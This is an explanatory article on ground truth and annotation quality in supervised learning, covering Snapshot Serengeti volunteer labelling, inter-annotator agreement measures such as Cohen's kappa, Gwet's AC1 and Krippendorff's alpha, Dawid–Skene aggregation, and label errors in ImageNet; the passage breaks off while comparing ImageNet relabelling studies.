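# Ground truth and label quality in supervised learning for complex AI tasks

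## What a label is and who decides that it is correct

Supervised learning builds an AI system from examples that come with the right answer attached. Each example is an input, such as a photograph, a sentence, an X-ray or a piece of code, and the answer attached to it is its label. The person or model that assigns the label is an annotator. Ground truth usually means the set of labels that developers treat as correct.

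Suppose an ecologist has 10,000 photographs from automatic cameras on a savannah, each labelled with the animal it shows. She sets aside 2,000 as a test set and uses the other 8,000, the training set, to train a model. During training, the model guesses the animal in each photograph, and a program compares the guess with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the label slightly more probable next time. After many rounds, the ecologist runs the model on the test set, which it has never processed. The model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels.

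Nobody looks at the animals during training or testing, so both depend on the labels. A wrong label has a different effect in each set. In the training set, a zebra labelled "wildebeest" pushes the model slightly towards the wrong answer. If such errors are random, the correct labels mostly outweigh them, but the model needs extra training data, and a later section calculates how much. If the errors follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern. A wrong label in the test set doesn't change the model, but it distorts the measurement of the model's accuracy. If 100 of the 2,000 test labels are wrong, a model that identifies every animal correctly scores 95%, and a model that has learned exactly the same mistakes from its training set scores 100%. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), a simulation study of satellite mapping, reports that researchers usually assume their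 test labels are perfect, and that errors in those labels can make the apparent accuracy very different from the real one.

### One label from start to finish

Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife survey in Tanzania, shows how a label is made, because its organisers published every volunteer's vote. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) reports that 225 cameras took 1.2 million bursts of one to three pictures between 2010 and 2013, and that more than 28,000 registered volunteers recorded on a website what they saw in them. One burst, for example, is labelled "impala".

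Before anyone could vote, the ecologists had to choose the categories, and they settled on 48. All hares share one category, while lions have two, one for males and one for females with cubs. These choices reflect what the ecologists wanted to count, and they limit what any annotator can get right. One photograph showed a duiker, a small antelope missing from the list, so every available answer was wrong. The choice of categories also affects accuracy scores. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a team classifying the surface of Mars whose model's accuracy rose from 74% to 92% when the team merged 14 terrain types into 5. Which result is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions.

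The guidelines then define each label and set out what annotators should do in doubtful cases. The Serengeti volunteers got a short tutorial but no "I don't know" button, because testers of a prototype had pressed it too often. Leaving out the button saved effort, but it also meant that volunteers assigned a species to pictures nobody could identify.

The Serengeti annotators were unpaid and took no qualifying test. Commercial developers more often buy labels from specialised firms and platforms. Miceli (2022) found in *Whose Truth?* that workers there are cut off from the people who build the models. An annotator who thinks a category makes no sense may have nobody to tell. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. All ten said that choosing annotators was a major decision, and most said that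 cost or time kept them from regularly using the experts they would have preferred.

The website showed each burst to several volunteers. It withdrew the burst once ten had given the same answer, once enough had reported no animal, or otherwise after 25 classifications. The impala burst reached 25 without ten matching answers. Six volunteers chose impala, five Grant's gazelle, four dik-dik, three reedbuck, three Thomson's gazelle and one waterbuck, and three saw no animal.

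Combining such votes into one label is called aggregation. The project used the simplest rule, which picks the species with the most votes, so the burst was correctly labelled an impala with six votes out of 25. Other rules, such as giving more weight to volunteers with a good record, can produce different labels from the same votes. The alternative to counting votes is adjudication, in which people settle a doubtful case by discussion or refer it to another expert. Swanson and colleagues used adjudication to check the volunteers' labels. Five experienced researchers classified 4,149 bursts, and two of the paper's authors decided the cases where an expert contradicted the volunteers or found the picture very hard. The volunteers' label was judged correct in 96.6% of cases. Of the 142 failures, 65 were clearly the wrong species, 42 named only one of two species present, and 30 were pictures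 the experts themselves declared impossible to identify. The 96.6% may be slightly too high, because nobody rechecked easy-looking pictures on which the expert and the volunteers agreed.

More votes help up to a point. A follow-up restricted to pictures with one species, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016), found that volunteers' pooled labels were correct 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for single experts. But for very rare animals such as civets and striped hyenas, labels stayed unreliable even with 30 volunteers. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but can't correct one that most people make.

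When organisers release a dataset, they decide how much of this history to include. The Serengeti team published the raw votes and the expert answers alongside the final labels. A widely used mushroom dataset instead labels species of unknown edibility "poisonous". Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody can now tell from the data which species those were.

Any revision of the labels comes from users. In *Data label errors*, a thread on the DrivenData competition forum, one participant went through Serengeti pictures with suspect labels, including a lioness in the dark and a scene that looked empty, and guessed that the labelling quality was "part of the challenge". A dataset's maintainers must then either correct it, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, or leave known mistakes in place. Either way, the labels can remain in use for a long time. *Data and code release of Paying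 Attention to Other Animal Detections* (2026) still includes a training set and a test set drawn from the Serengeti pictures.

### Where the term "ground truth" comes from

"Ground truth" once referred to what someone found by going to a place and looking, rather than to the result of a vote. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces the phrase to an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth, and finds the technical sense in American military reconnaissance papers from early 1964. There it meant establishing the actual state of the terrain that an aircraft had surveyed. According to one of the papers, this involved hourly weather reports for the preceding day, flash photographs of the target and airport logs. Civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, was using the term by 1965.

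Williams (1972), in *Thermography*, called the term "ground truth" "simplistic, meaningless, and misleading" because it suggested that looking at something on the ground is enough to learn the truth about it. Woodhouse gives the example of weather stations in Greenland, which measure how much sunlight the ice reflects over a patch of at most 346 square metres, whereas one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. The stations overstated the reflectivity of the larger area by up to 10%, and scientists who treated their measurements as the truth tended to attribute the discrepancy to the satellite. Woodhouse would keep the term only for clear-cut categories, such as whether a field holds wheat.

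Machine learning adopted the term "ground truth", but in many cases nobody goes to the site to check. A Serengeti volunteer looks at the same photograph that the model will process, so the label is a second reading of the same evidence, whereas the reconnaissance officers wanted better evidence. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, finds three meanings in current use. Some authors still mean the best available measurement, others mean whatever the labellers recorded, and a third group rejects the idea of a single right answer and treats disagreement between annotators as information. He adds that the labels often come from another model, in quantities too large for anyone to check in detail.

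Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction, even an instrument reading, because someone chose the instrument, the place and the categories. That seems right, but some labels are still much harder to overturn than others.

### Four standards of correctness

Some labels can be checked against a better measurement. For example, if a radiologist marks a shadow on a scan as malignant, a biopsy can confirm or refute the label.

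Other labels are correct by convention. In Snapshot Serengeti, a hot-air balloon counts as "human" because the project uses that category for any human activity. Only the people who define the categories could change this, no matter how closely anyone inspects the balloon.

In mathematics and programming, an answer can often be checked automatically. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. These checks are easy to repeat and give the same result no matter who runs them, but they test only the conditions that someone wrote into them.

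The remaining labels rest on the judgement of a chosen group of people, for example about which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. There may be no fact to measure beyond their judgement, and the label is correct if it reports what they think. Which label is correct then depends entirely on who is chosen. Harvey and colleagues note that such a label can be wrong purely because of who gave it, as when a model supplies the answers in a task meant to record human preferences.

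Real datasets mix these standards. The impala label is in principle a matter of measurement, since a zoologist standing next to the animal could have settled the question. In practice, volunteers judged what the animal was, using categories that exist by convention. People can argue for a long time over whether a label is "wrong" if they are applying different standards.

### Agreement and correctness

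Lacking a better measurement, most teams check whether their annotators agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that the labelling gives the same result when repeated. Reliability is separate from validity, which means that the label captures what it was meant to capture.

Annotators can all agree on a label and still be wrong. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of new craters on Mars whose cataloguers counted a crater as "fresh" if the archive held one picture of the spot without the crater and a later picture with it. Careful annotators could apply that rule and agree every time. But if a crater formed shortly before the first picture of its location, they would all wrongly label it "not fresh".

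Teams can even increase agreement between annotators in ways that make the labels less valid. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team labelled whole exchanges instead of single sentences because annotators agreed more often that way. As a result, a remark about a woman's sexual conduct made three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition is part of what sways a listener.

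The impala is an unusual case of the reverse, in which annotators hardly agreed but the answer was right. Agreement was a good guide to correctness in the Serengeti data, where labels were right 99.9% of the time when votes were most concentrated and 71% when they were most scattered. Agreement stops being a guide when annotators' mistakes have the same source, such as a bad definition or a missing category.

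### Why annotators disagree

Annotators disagree for several reasons, and the vote count alone doesn't show which one applies. The simplest is label error, where a label is wrong by the dataset's own standard, as when a tired volunteer clicks on the wrong antelope.

Sometimes the item is ambiguous. Experts could not label 29 of 3,829 Serengeti pictures, nearly all because too little detail was visible. Text can also lack the detail needed to label it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) observes that whether a message containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. The annotator may not know who the writer is.

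Underspecified guidelines are a third cause. In "Berlin decided", an annotator could reasonably label Berlin as a place or an organisation unless the guidelines specify which. A similar ambiguity probably affected Serengeti volunteers who counted animals in pictures with a near and a distant group. Their counts fell into two clusters, and Swanson and colleagues presume that some volunteers had counted only the foreground.

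Finally, people can read the same clear item under the same clear rules and differ because their values do, for example over whether a joke is offensive. Differences that remain when nobody has made a mistake are called label variation. (Terms vary here. Harvey and colleagues keep "ambiguity" for defects in the instructions and call a hopeless item an "impossibility".)

For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had initially given exactly the same answer on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors, and counted as agreement the cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. People who can see a colleague's answer may be inclined to accept it, so the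 second figure doesn't measure independent agreement as the first does.

The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Retraining helps with careless annotators, rewriting helps with vague guidelines, and an ambiguous item needs more context or has to be removed. For differences in values, Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions, which can work by narrowing the question, say from "is this offensive?" to "does this contain a slur?", though annotators are then answering a different question. Teams sometimes misdiagnose the cause. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the instructions or the data were more likely at fault.

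Giving an annotator the same item again some weeks later is a fairly inexpensive way to check whether the first label was a careless mistake or a real judgment, since the annotator will probably repeat a judgment but not a mistake. Researchers have reported doing this in only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research.

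## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is percent agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same label. Suppose two people label the same 100 comments "toxic" or "not toxic". Both choose "toxic" for 45 comments and "not toxic" for another 45. They disagree on the remaining ten, and each person labels five of those "toxic". Their percent agreement is 90%.

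Some of that agreement would have occurred even if neither had read the comments. Each annotator used "toxic" half the time, so two people flipping coins would have matched on about 50 comments. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the annotators worked independently but each used every label as often as they actually did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates p_e by multiplying the shares of items that the two annotators gave each label, then adding up the products. In this example, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80, so the annotators achieved 80% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

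### Rare labels

Now suppose that toxic comments are rarer. The annotators agree on "toxic" for 5 comments and on "not toxic" for 85. They again disagree on 10, with each annotator labeling 5 of those "toxic". Percent agreement is still 90%, but each annotator now uses "toxic" for only 10 comments in 100, so p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ drops to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

In practice, kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but nearly all the answers were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, with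 the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians disagree about whether it is a flaw that kappa falls when one label is rare. Gwet (2008) argues in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that it is. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of comments correctly, whatever the true label, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of comments no matter how common toxic ones are. But by Gwet's formula their kappa is 0.64 if half the comments are toxic, 0.25 if 5% are and 0.07 if 1% are, even though they are equally accurate in all three cases.

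Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different p_e. Gwet reasons that agreement by chance arises only on items where at least one annotator guesses. Annotators who guess a lot would spread their labels evenly, so very uneven labels suggest that they guessed little. For two labels, he sets p_e to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "toxic" labels. This p_e gets smaller as the label gets rarer.

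Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is how often two independent annotators would be expected to disagree, which makes it an odd standard for agreement. In their most extreme example, two annotators each say "yes" to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. They never agree on a "no". Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

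Gwet's complaint is fair when someone compares annotators across datasets, because kappa mixes their skill with the frequency of the labels. But Vach and Gerke seem closer to the truth when the goal is to judge a dataset. A team that wants a model to find toxic comments needs labels that identify them, and in the second example, when one annotator says "toxic", the other agrees only half the time. Reporting agreement for each label separately helps. If both annotators chose a label for *a* items and only one did for *b* + *c* items, agreement on that label is 2a/(2a + b + c).

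| | "Toxic" common (45, 5, 5, 45) | "Toxic" rare (5, 5, 5, 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "toxic" | 90% | 50% |
| Agreement on "not toxic" | 90% | 94% |

For the dogs' left eyes, these figures were 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". They tell a breeder more than either coefficient does.

### Many annotators and ordered labels

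Cohen's kappa works only for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, extends it to more by measuring how often two annotators picked at random would agree on an item. The impala burst from Snapshot Serengeti had 25 votes, which make 300 pairs of volunteers. The six votes for impala contain 15 matching pairs, the five for Grant's gazelle contain 10, and the other labels bring the total to 40, so agreement on this burst was 40/300, or 13%. In general, if n_j of an item's n annotators chose label j, agreement on the item is the sum of n_j(n_j − 1) over all labels, divided by n(n − 1). The average over all items is p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share of the votes. Kappa is then calculated from p_o and p_e with Cohen's formula.

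This calculation requires the same number of votes for every item, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures for language data. Snapshot Serengeti withdrew easy bursts early and kept doubtful ones for longer, so Fleiss' kappa would not fit its data. Krippendorff's alpha would. Krippendorff (2021), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, lists any number of annotators, any type of scale and missing labels among the cases it covers. Alpha starts from disagreement:

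α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. The user chooses the distance. For unordered labels such as species, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference, so confusing 1 with 3 counts four times as much as confusing 1 with 2. For ordered labels without fixed spacing, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe", it depends on how many of the dataset's labels lie between the two.

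For example, two annotators rate four comments from 1 (harmless) to 3 (severe). They give 1 and 1 to one comment, 3 and 3 to another, and 1 and 2 to a third. Only one of them rates the fourth comment, so it is excluded. If all mismatches count the same, D_o is 1/3. The six remaining ratings make 15 possible pairs, of which 11 are mismatches, so D_e is 11/15 and α is 0.55. With squared differences, D_o is still 1/3, but D_e rises to 29/15 and α to 0.83. α is higher because squared differences take into account that the only disagreement was by one point. Weighted kappa also takes the size of disagreements into account, for two annotators.

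With two annotators, unordered labels and no missing labels, alpha almost equals Scott's pi, a measure from 1955 that averages the two annotators' label frequencies before calculating p_e. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case, which is roughly right only if the two annotators use each label about as often as each other. All these measures share the problem with rare labels, which affects every kappa-like measure according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*.

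### What counts as good agreement

A kappa of 0.44 is hard to interpret alone, so researchers often look it up in a table of verbal grades. In the best-known table, from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows that the statistician Douglas Altman later kept the boundaries but changed the names. The vets' 0.18 is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Altman's.

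Krippendorff, writing for researchers who code the content of newspapers and broadcasts, recommended stricter thresholds, with an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. These are also conventions, and how much disagreement a project can tolerate depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

Fixed cut-offs are also a problem because kappa depends on the number of labels as well as their frequency. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time, with independent and evenly spread mistakes, have a "moderate" kappa of 0.49 if there are two equally common labels and a "substantial" kappa of 0.69 if there are ten. The grade also changes with the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, one pair of raters had a "moderate" kappa of 0.565 and a "substantial" AC1 of 0.757 on the same data. Vach and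 Gerke argue against applying the Landis and Koch grades to AC1, since it is usually higher than kappa.

Small samples add uncertainty. Kowalska and colleagues' rearranged data gave a kappa of 0.77, but with only 60 eyes the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 1, which spans "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. James recommends reporting such intervals and cites a 2021 proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with a comparison against repetitions of the same labelling task.

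### Boxes, passages and free text

Kappa needs a fixed list of items and a fixed set of labels. If two annotators draw boxes around the cars in a photograph, they may draw different numbers of boxes, and two boxes around the same car will rarely match to the pixel. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one. Two squares ten pixels wide, one shifted sideways by two pixels, share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, so the result is 0.67. Projects often count two boxes as the same object if the result is above 0.5.

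For text spans, such as the names of people in an article, James describes treating one annotator's spans as the reference and scoring the other's against them. If the reference annotator marks ten names, the other marks eight, and six match exactly, then 75% of the other annotator's spans are in the reference and 60% of the reference spans were found. The F1 score, the standard way of combining these two percentages, is 0.67. It is the same whichever annotator serves as the reference.

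Chance agreement is hard to define here because p_e depends partly on how many passages both annotators left unmarked. An article contains a huge number of possible passages, and almost all of them would count as agreement. F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out the passages that neither annotator marked. Its formula, 2a/(2a + b + c), is the same as the one for agreement on a single label. If the unmarked passages were counted, kappa would approach F1 as their number grew. However, F1 with exact matching treats a span that is one word too long as a complete miss. Gamma, a newer measure, pairs up the annotators' spans, allows for small shifts in their boundaries and then corrects for chance.

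In free text, such as summaries or explanations, two annotators may never write the same sentence. One option is to compute alpha with a custom distance, which the R package *krippendorffsalpha* supports. D_o then measures the distance between two people's texts about the same item, and D_e measures the distance between texts about different items. But the result depends heavily on the distance chosen. A count of shared words, for example, would put "the scan shows a tumour" very close to "the scan shows no tumour".

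### Estimating labels and error rates together

Agreement scores don't say which label to use when annotators differ. Majority voting does, but it gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. If a project knows each annotator's error rates from items with known answers, it can weight the votes accordingly. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way of doing this without any known answers, and it is still in wide use. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes it as two alternating steps. With a starting guess, the procedure is:

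1. Guess the true label of every item, for example from the share of votes that each label received.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label. An annotator might say "toxic" for 80% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones. Also estimate how common each label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item. Then go back to step 2, and stop once the numbers barely change.

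In step 3, the probability of a label is proportional to its overall frequency multiplied by the probability of each annotator's answer if that label were true. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, one annotator who is right 90% of the time says "yes", and two who are right 60% of the time say "no". The product for "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, since both weaker annotators would have to be wrong. The product for "no" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.072/0.090 = 0.8, even though most of the annotators said "no". If only 10% of items were "yes" overall, the same three answers would give "yes" a probability of 0.31.

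On the next pass, this item adds 0.8 of a correct answer to the strong annotator's record and 0.2 to each of the others. Over many items, annotators whose answers fit the emerging consensus gain weight and the others lose it. The error rates also help with an annotator who makes a consistent mistake, such as calling every antelope a gazelle, because the model can treat that person's "gazelle" label as weak evidence.

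The method assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. If the two weaker annotators had learned the same wrong rule, their agreement would count as evidence that both were reliable. The problem also applies to AI annotators. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) combines several AI readers of administrative documents and notes that, without reference labels, a model of this kind "recovers at best the readers' consensus". Its solution is to train another model on reference labels.

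With only two annotators, the votes don't contain enough information to determine each annotator's error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two AI classifiers, but used 400 human labels to set the starting values. The method also suits categories better than ratings. On a five-point scale, it must estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. *AGORA* (2026) also points out that it is the wrong model if the underlying quality is continuous, because it treats the five points as separate classes.

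Dawid–Skene also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item with a given true label, so a lion at night is as easy to label as a lion at noon. A later model, GLAD, drops this assumption. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a version of GLAD in which the probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 and 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1.

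### One truth or several

All these methods are meant to find one correct label per item. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to ask whether that is the right goal. They divide the causes of wrong labels into three parts. Item difficulty affects everyone, as when a vague claim about a study misleads all the annotators. Annotator bias is a lasting tendency of one person, such as missing medical claims for lack of training. Situational noise is temporary, such as the effect of tiredness. In their model, these parts add up to a score, and a curve converts the score into the probability of labelling the item correctly.

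They then add annotator–item alignment, a stable difference in how one person understands a particular item. For example, one person might always judge "You're being ridiculous" to be offensive, while another always judges it not to be. If such differences are large, each annotator has an individual truth, and a label is a mistake only if it doesn't express what its annotator thinks.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs covered in a later section. For each pair, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense.

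When all annotators were judged against a shared truth, the correct label for each item was the one with the most approved explanations. Mistakes then varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). The odds of a mistake were nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this is partly circular, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. There was also some situational noise (0.22), but the two "trials" used to estimate it were two ways of scoring the same label, so it doesn't measure how much a person's answers vary from day to day.

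Under individual truths, a label was a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation for it. By this definition, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19) and hardly any was between items (0.05). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items, which suggests that they had a definite reading even where others disagreed.

In a final analysis, Chew and colleagues modelled who approved whose explanations. Approval varied with the person judging (1.08), the item (0.97) and the particular pair of people (0.48), but hardly at all with who had written the explanation (0.13). They conclude that individual truths describe this task better, but the evidence looks mixed. By their own criterion, approval should have varied much more with the writer and the pair than with the item, and it varied less. The large differences between judges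 could mean only that some people approve more readily than others. The pairs also included people judging their own explanations, and there were only four annotators. The researchers say that the pattern is evidence for individual truths but not proof, since two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

The distinction still matters in practice, because a team that finds stable differences between people should keep each annotator's labels instead of merging them.

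### Mistakes that annotators share

Correcting for chance doesn't rule out shared mistakes, such as those in the Mars crater catalogue. Suppose two annotators agree on 82% of items, with two equally common labels and a kappa of 0.64. Each could be right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. But they could also both be wrong on the same 25% of items and each be wrong on half of the 18% where they disagree, which would make each right only 66% of the time. Percent agreement and kappa are the same in both cases. If the annotators made all the same mistakes, kappa would be 1.

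Agreement also does not show that a category makes sense. Two graphologists whose manual treats left-leaning letters as a sign of a reserved character could agree on every handwriting sample, but their perfect kappa would not be evidence of the writers' character.

Agreement between annotators can't establish that their mistakes are independent, an assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Testing this requires checking a random sample of the labels against better evidence to see whether the annotators make mistakes on the same items.

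## ImageNet: photographs that had one label each

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image classifiers. The usual version, ImageNet-1k, dates from 2012 and has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The labels of another 100,000 test images are secret, so most researchers report accuracy on the validation set. Since 2020, several teams have relabelled some or all of the validation images, and they disagree about how many of the original labels are wrong.

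### How each photograph got its label

The organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes three steps in building the dataset. They took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. They then typed each category's synonyms into image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into other languages. Finally, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and selected the pictures that contained the object.

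Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the search query fixed the label before anyone looked at the picture. Workers could only accept or reject that label. They didn't know what the other 999 categories were, and they were told to ignore clutter. If a search for "desk" found a photograph of a desk with a monitor and keyboard, the photograph could enter the dataset only as "desk".

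The organisers rechecked 1,500 test images and found five errors, which suggests that 99.7% of the labels were right. But a wrong label can look right to someone who hasn't seen the alternatives. An image labelled "passenger car" may show a school bus, which has its own category, and few people can tell apart the 24 terrier breeds on the list.

Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators choose between candidate labels for 10,000 validation images. They found objects from more than one category in 2,156 images. In 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the one in ImageNet's label. Models still predicted ImageNet's label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, they tended to answer "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) for pictures in which people noticed the military uniform first. The models had apparently learned to guess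 which object was named in the search query used to find the image, which is useful only on ImageNet.

### Accepting more than one answer

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tried to give each validation image every label that applied to it. Nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, so they used six image classifiers to propose about seven labels per image. When all the models agreed with the original label, they kept it without human review, which left 24,889 images to check. Five crowd workers judged each proposed label, answering "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise.

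The researchers combined these answers with the Dawid–Skene method. For animals, which crowd workers often confuse, they counted the original label as a sixth vote. The resulting set, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the remaining 3,163 images, which had ended up with no label.

Single-label scoring counts a model's top answer as correct only if it matches the image's one official label, while ReaL's multi-label scoring accepts any label in the image's set. For example, one picture of a toolkit has the original label "hammer", so the answer "screwdriver" is wrong under single-label scoring but right under ReaL's.

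Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 extra points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the later progress was therefore skill at guessing which of several valid labels was the official one. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time.

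Keeping labels that all the models supported, without checking them, would have missed any mistakes the models had learned from ImageNet. It also left those images no chance of gaining a second label.

### Finding suspect labels with a model

Confident learning is a way of using a model's predictions to decide which labels people should check first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from the existing labels and the probabilities that a model assigns to each category for each example. The model must not have trained on the example it is judging, because it might simply repeat the label. The method then works as follows:

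1. For each category, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the category. This average is the category's threshold.
2. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
3. If that category differs from the label, count the example as a suspected error of that kind, such as "labelled cheetah, probably leopard".

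Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cheetahs and 0.6 for leopards. A picture labelled "cheetah" that scores 0.65 for leopard and 0.3 for cheetah counts as a possible labelling error. If it scored 0.55 for leopard and 0.4 for cheetah, leopard would still be the model's top prediction, but the picture wouldn't count, because the model usually scores leopards higher than that. After scaling, the counts also give an estimate of the total number of wrong labels.

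Like Dawid–Skene, the method ignores differences in difficulty between pictures of the same category. It can make mistakes on unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, did not match those that people recognised. The method's output is therefore best treated as a list of labels to check.

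Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used it this way on ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a sample for the two largest datasets, and said whether they saw the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. On average, they confirmed about half of the suspected errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

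In ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 images, and workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of them, or 6% of the validation set. Experts then reviewed a sample that included unflagged images, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. That figure includes images that were labeled correctly but also fit another label. Without them, the experts' answers imply that the given label was wrong for about 9% of images.

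Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But the order changed much more when the researchers scored the models on only the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning the pattern of mistakes in the labels. They calculated that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on a test set in which about 9% of images had such errors, compared with 3% in ImageNet.

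Some of this reversal comes from how the test was set up. If the original label is wrong, an answer that matches it can't also match the correction. The corrections also came from suggestions based on ResNet-50's predictions, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second, so the test probably favoured models that resemble it.

### Categories that don't fit their pictures

By 2024, four studies had published corrections to ImageNet's labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. They found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by at least two of the studies, but that the studies agreed on only 33% of all validation images.

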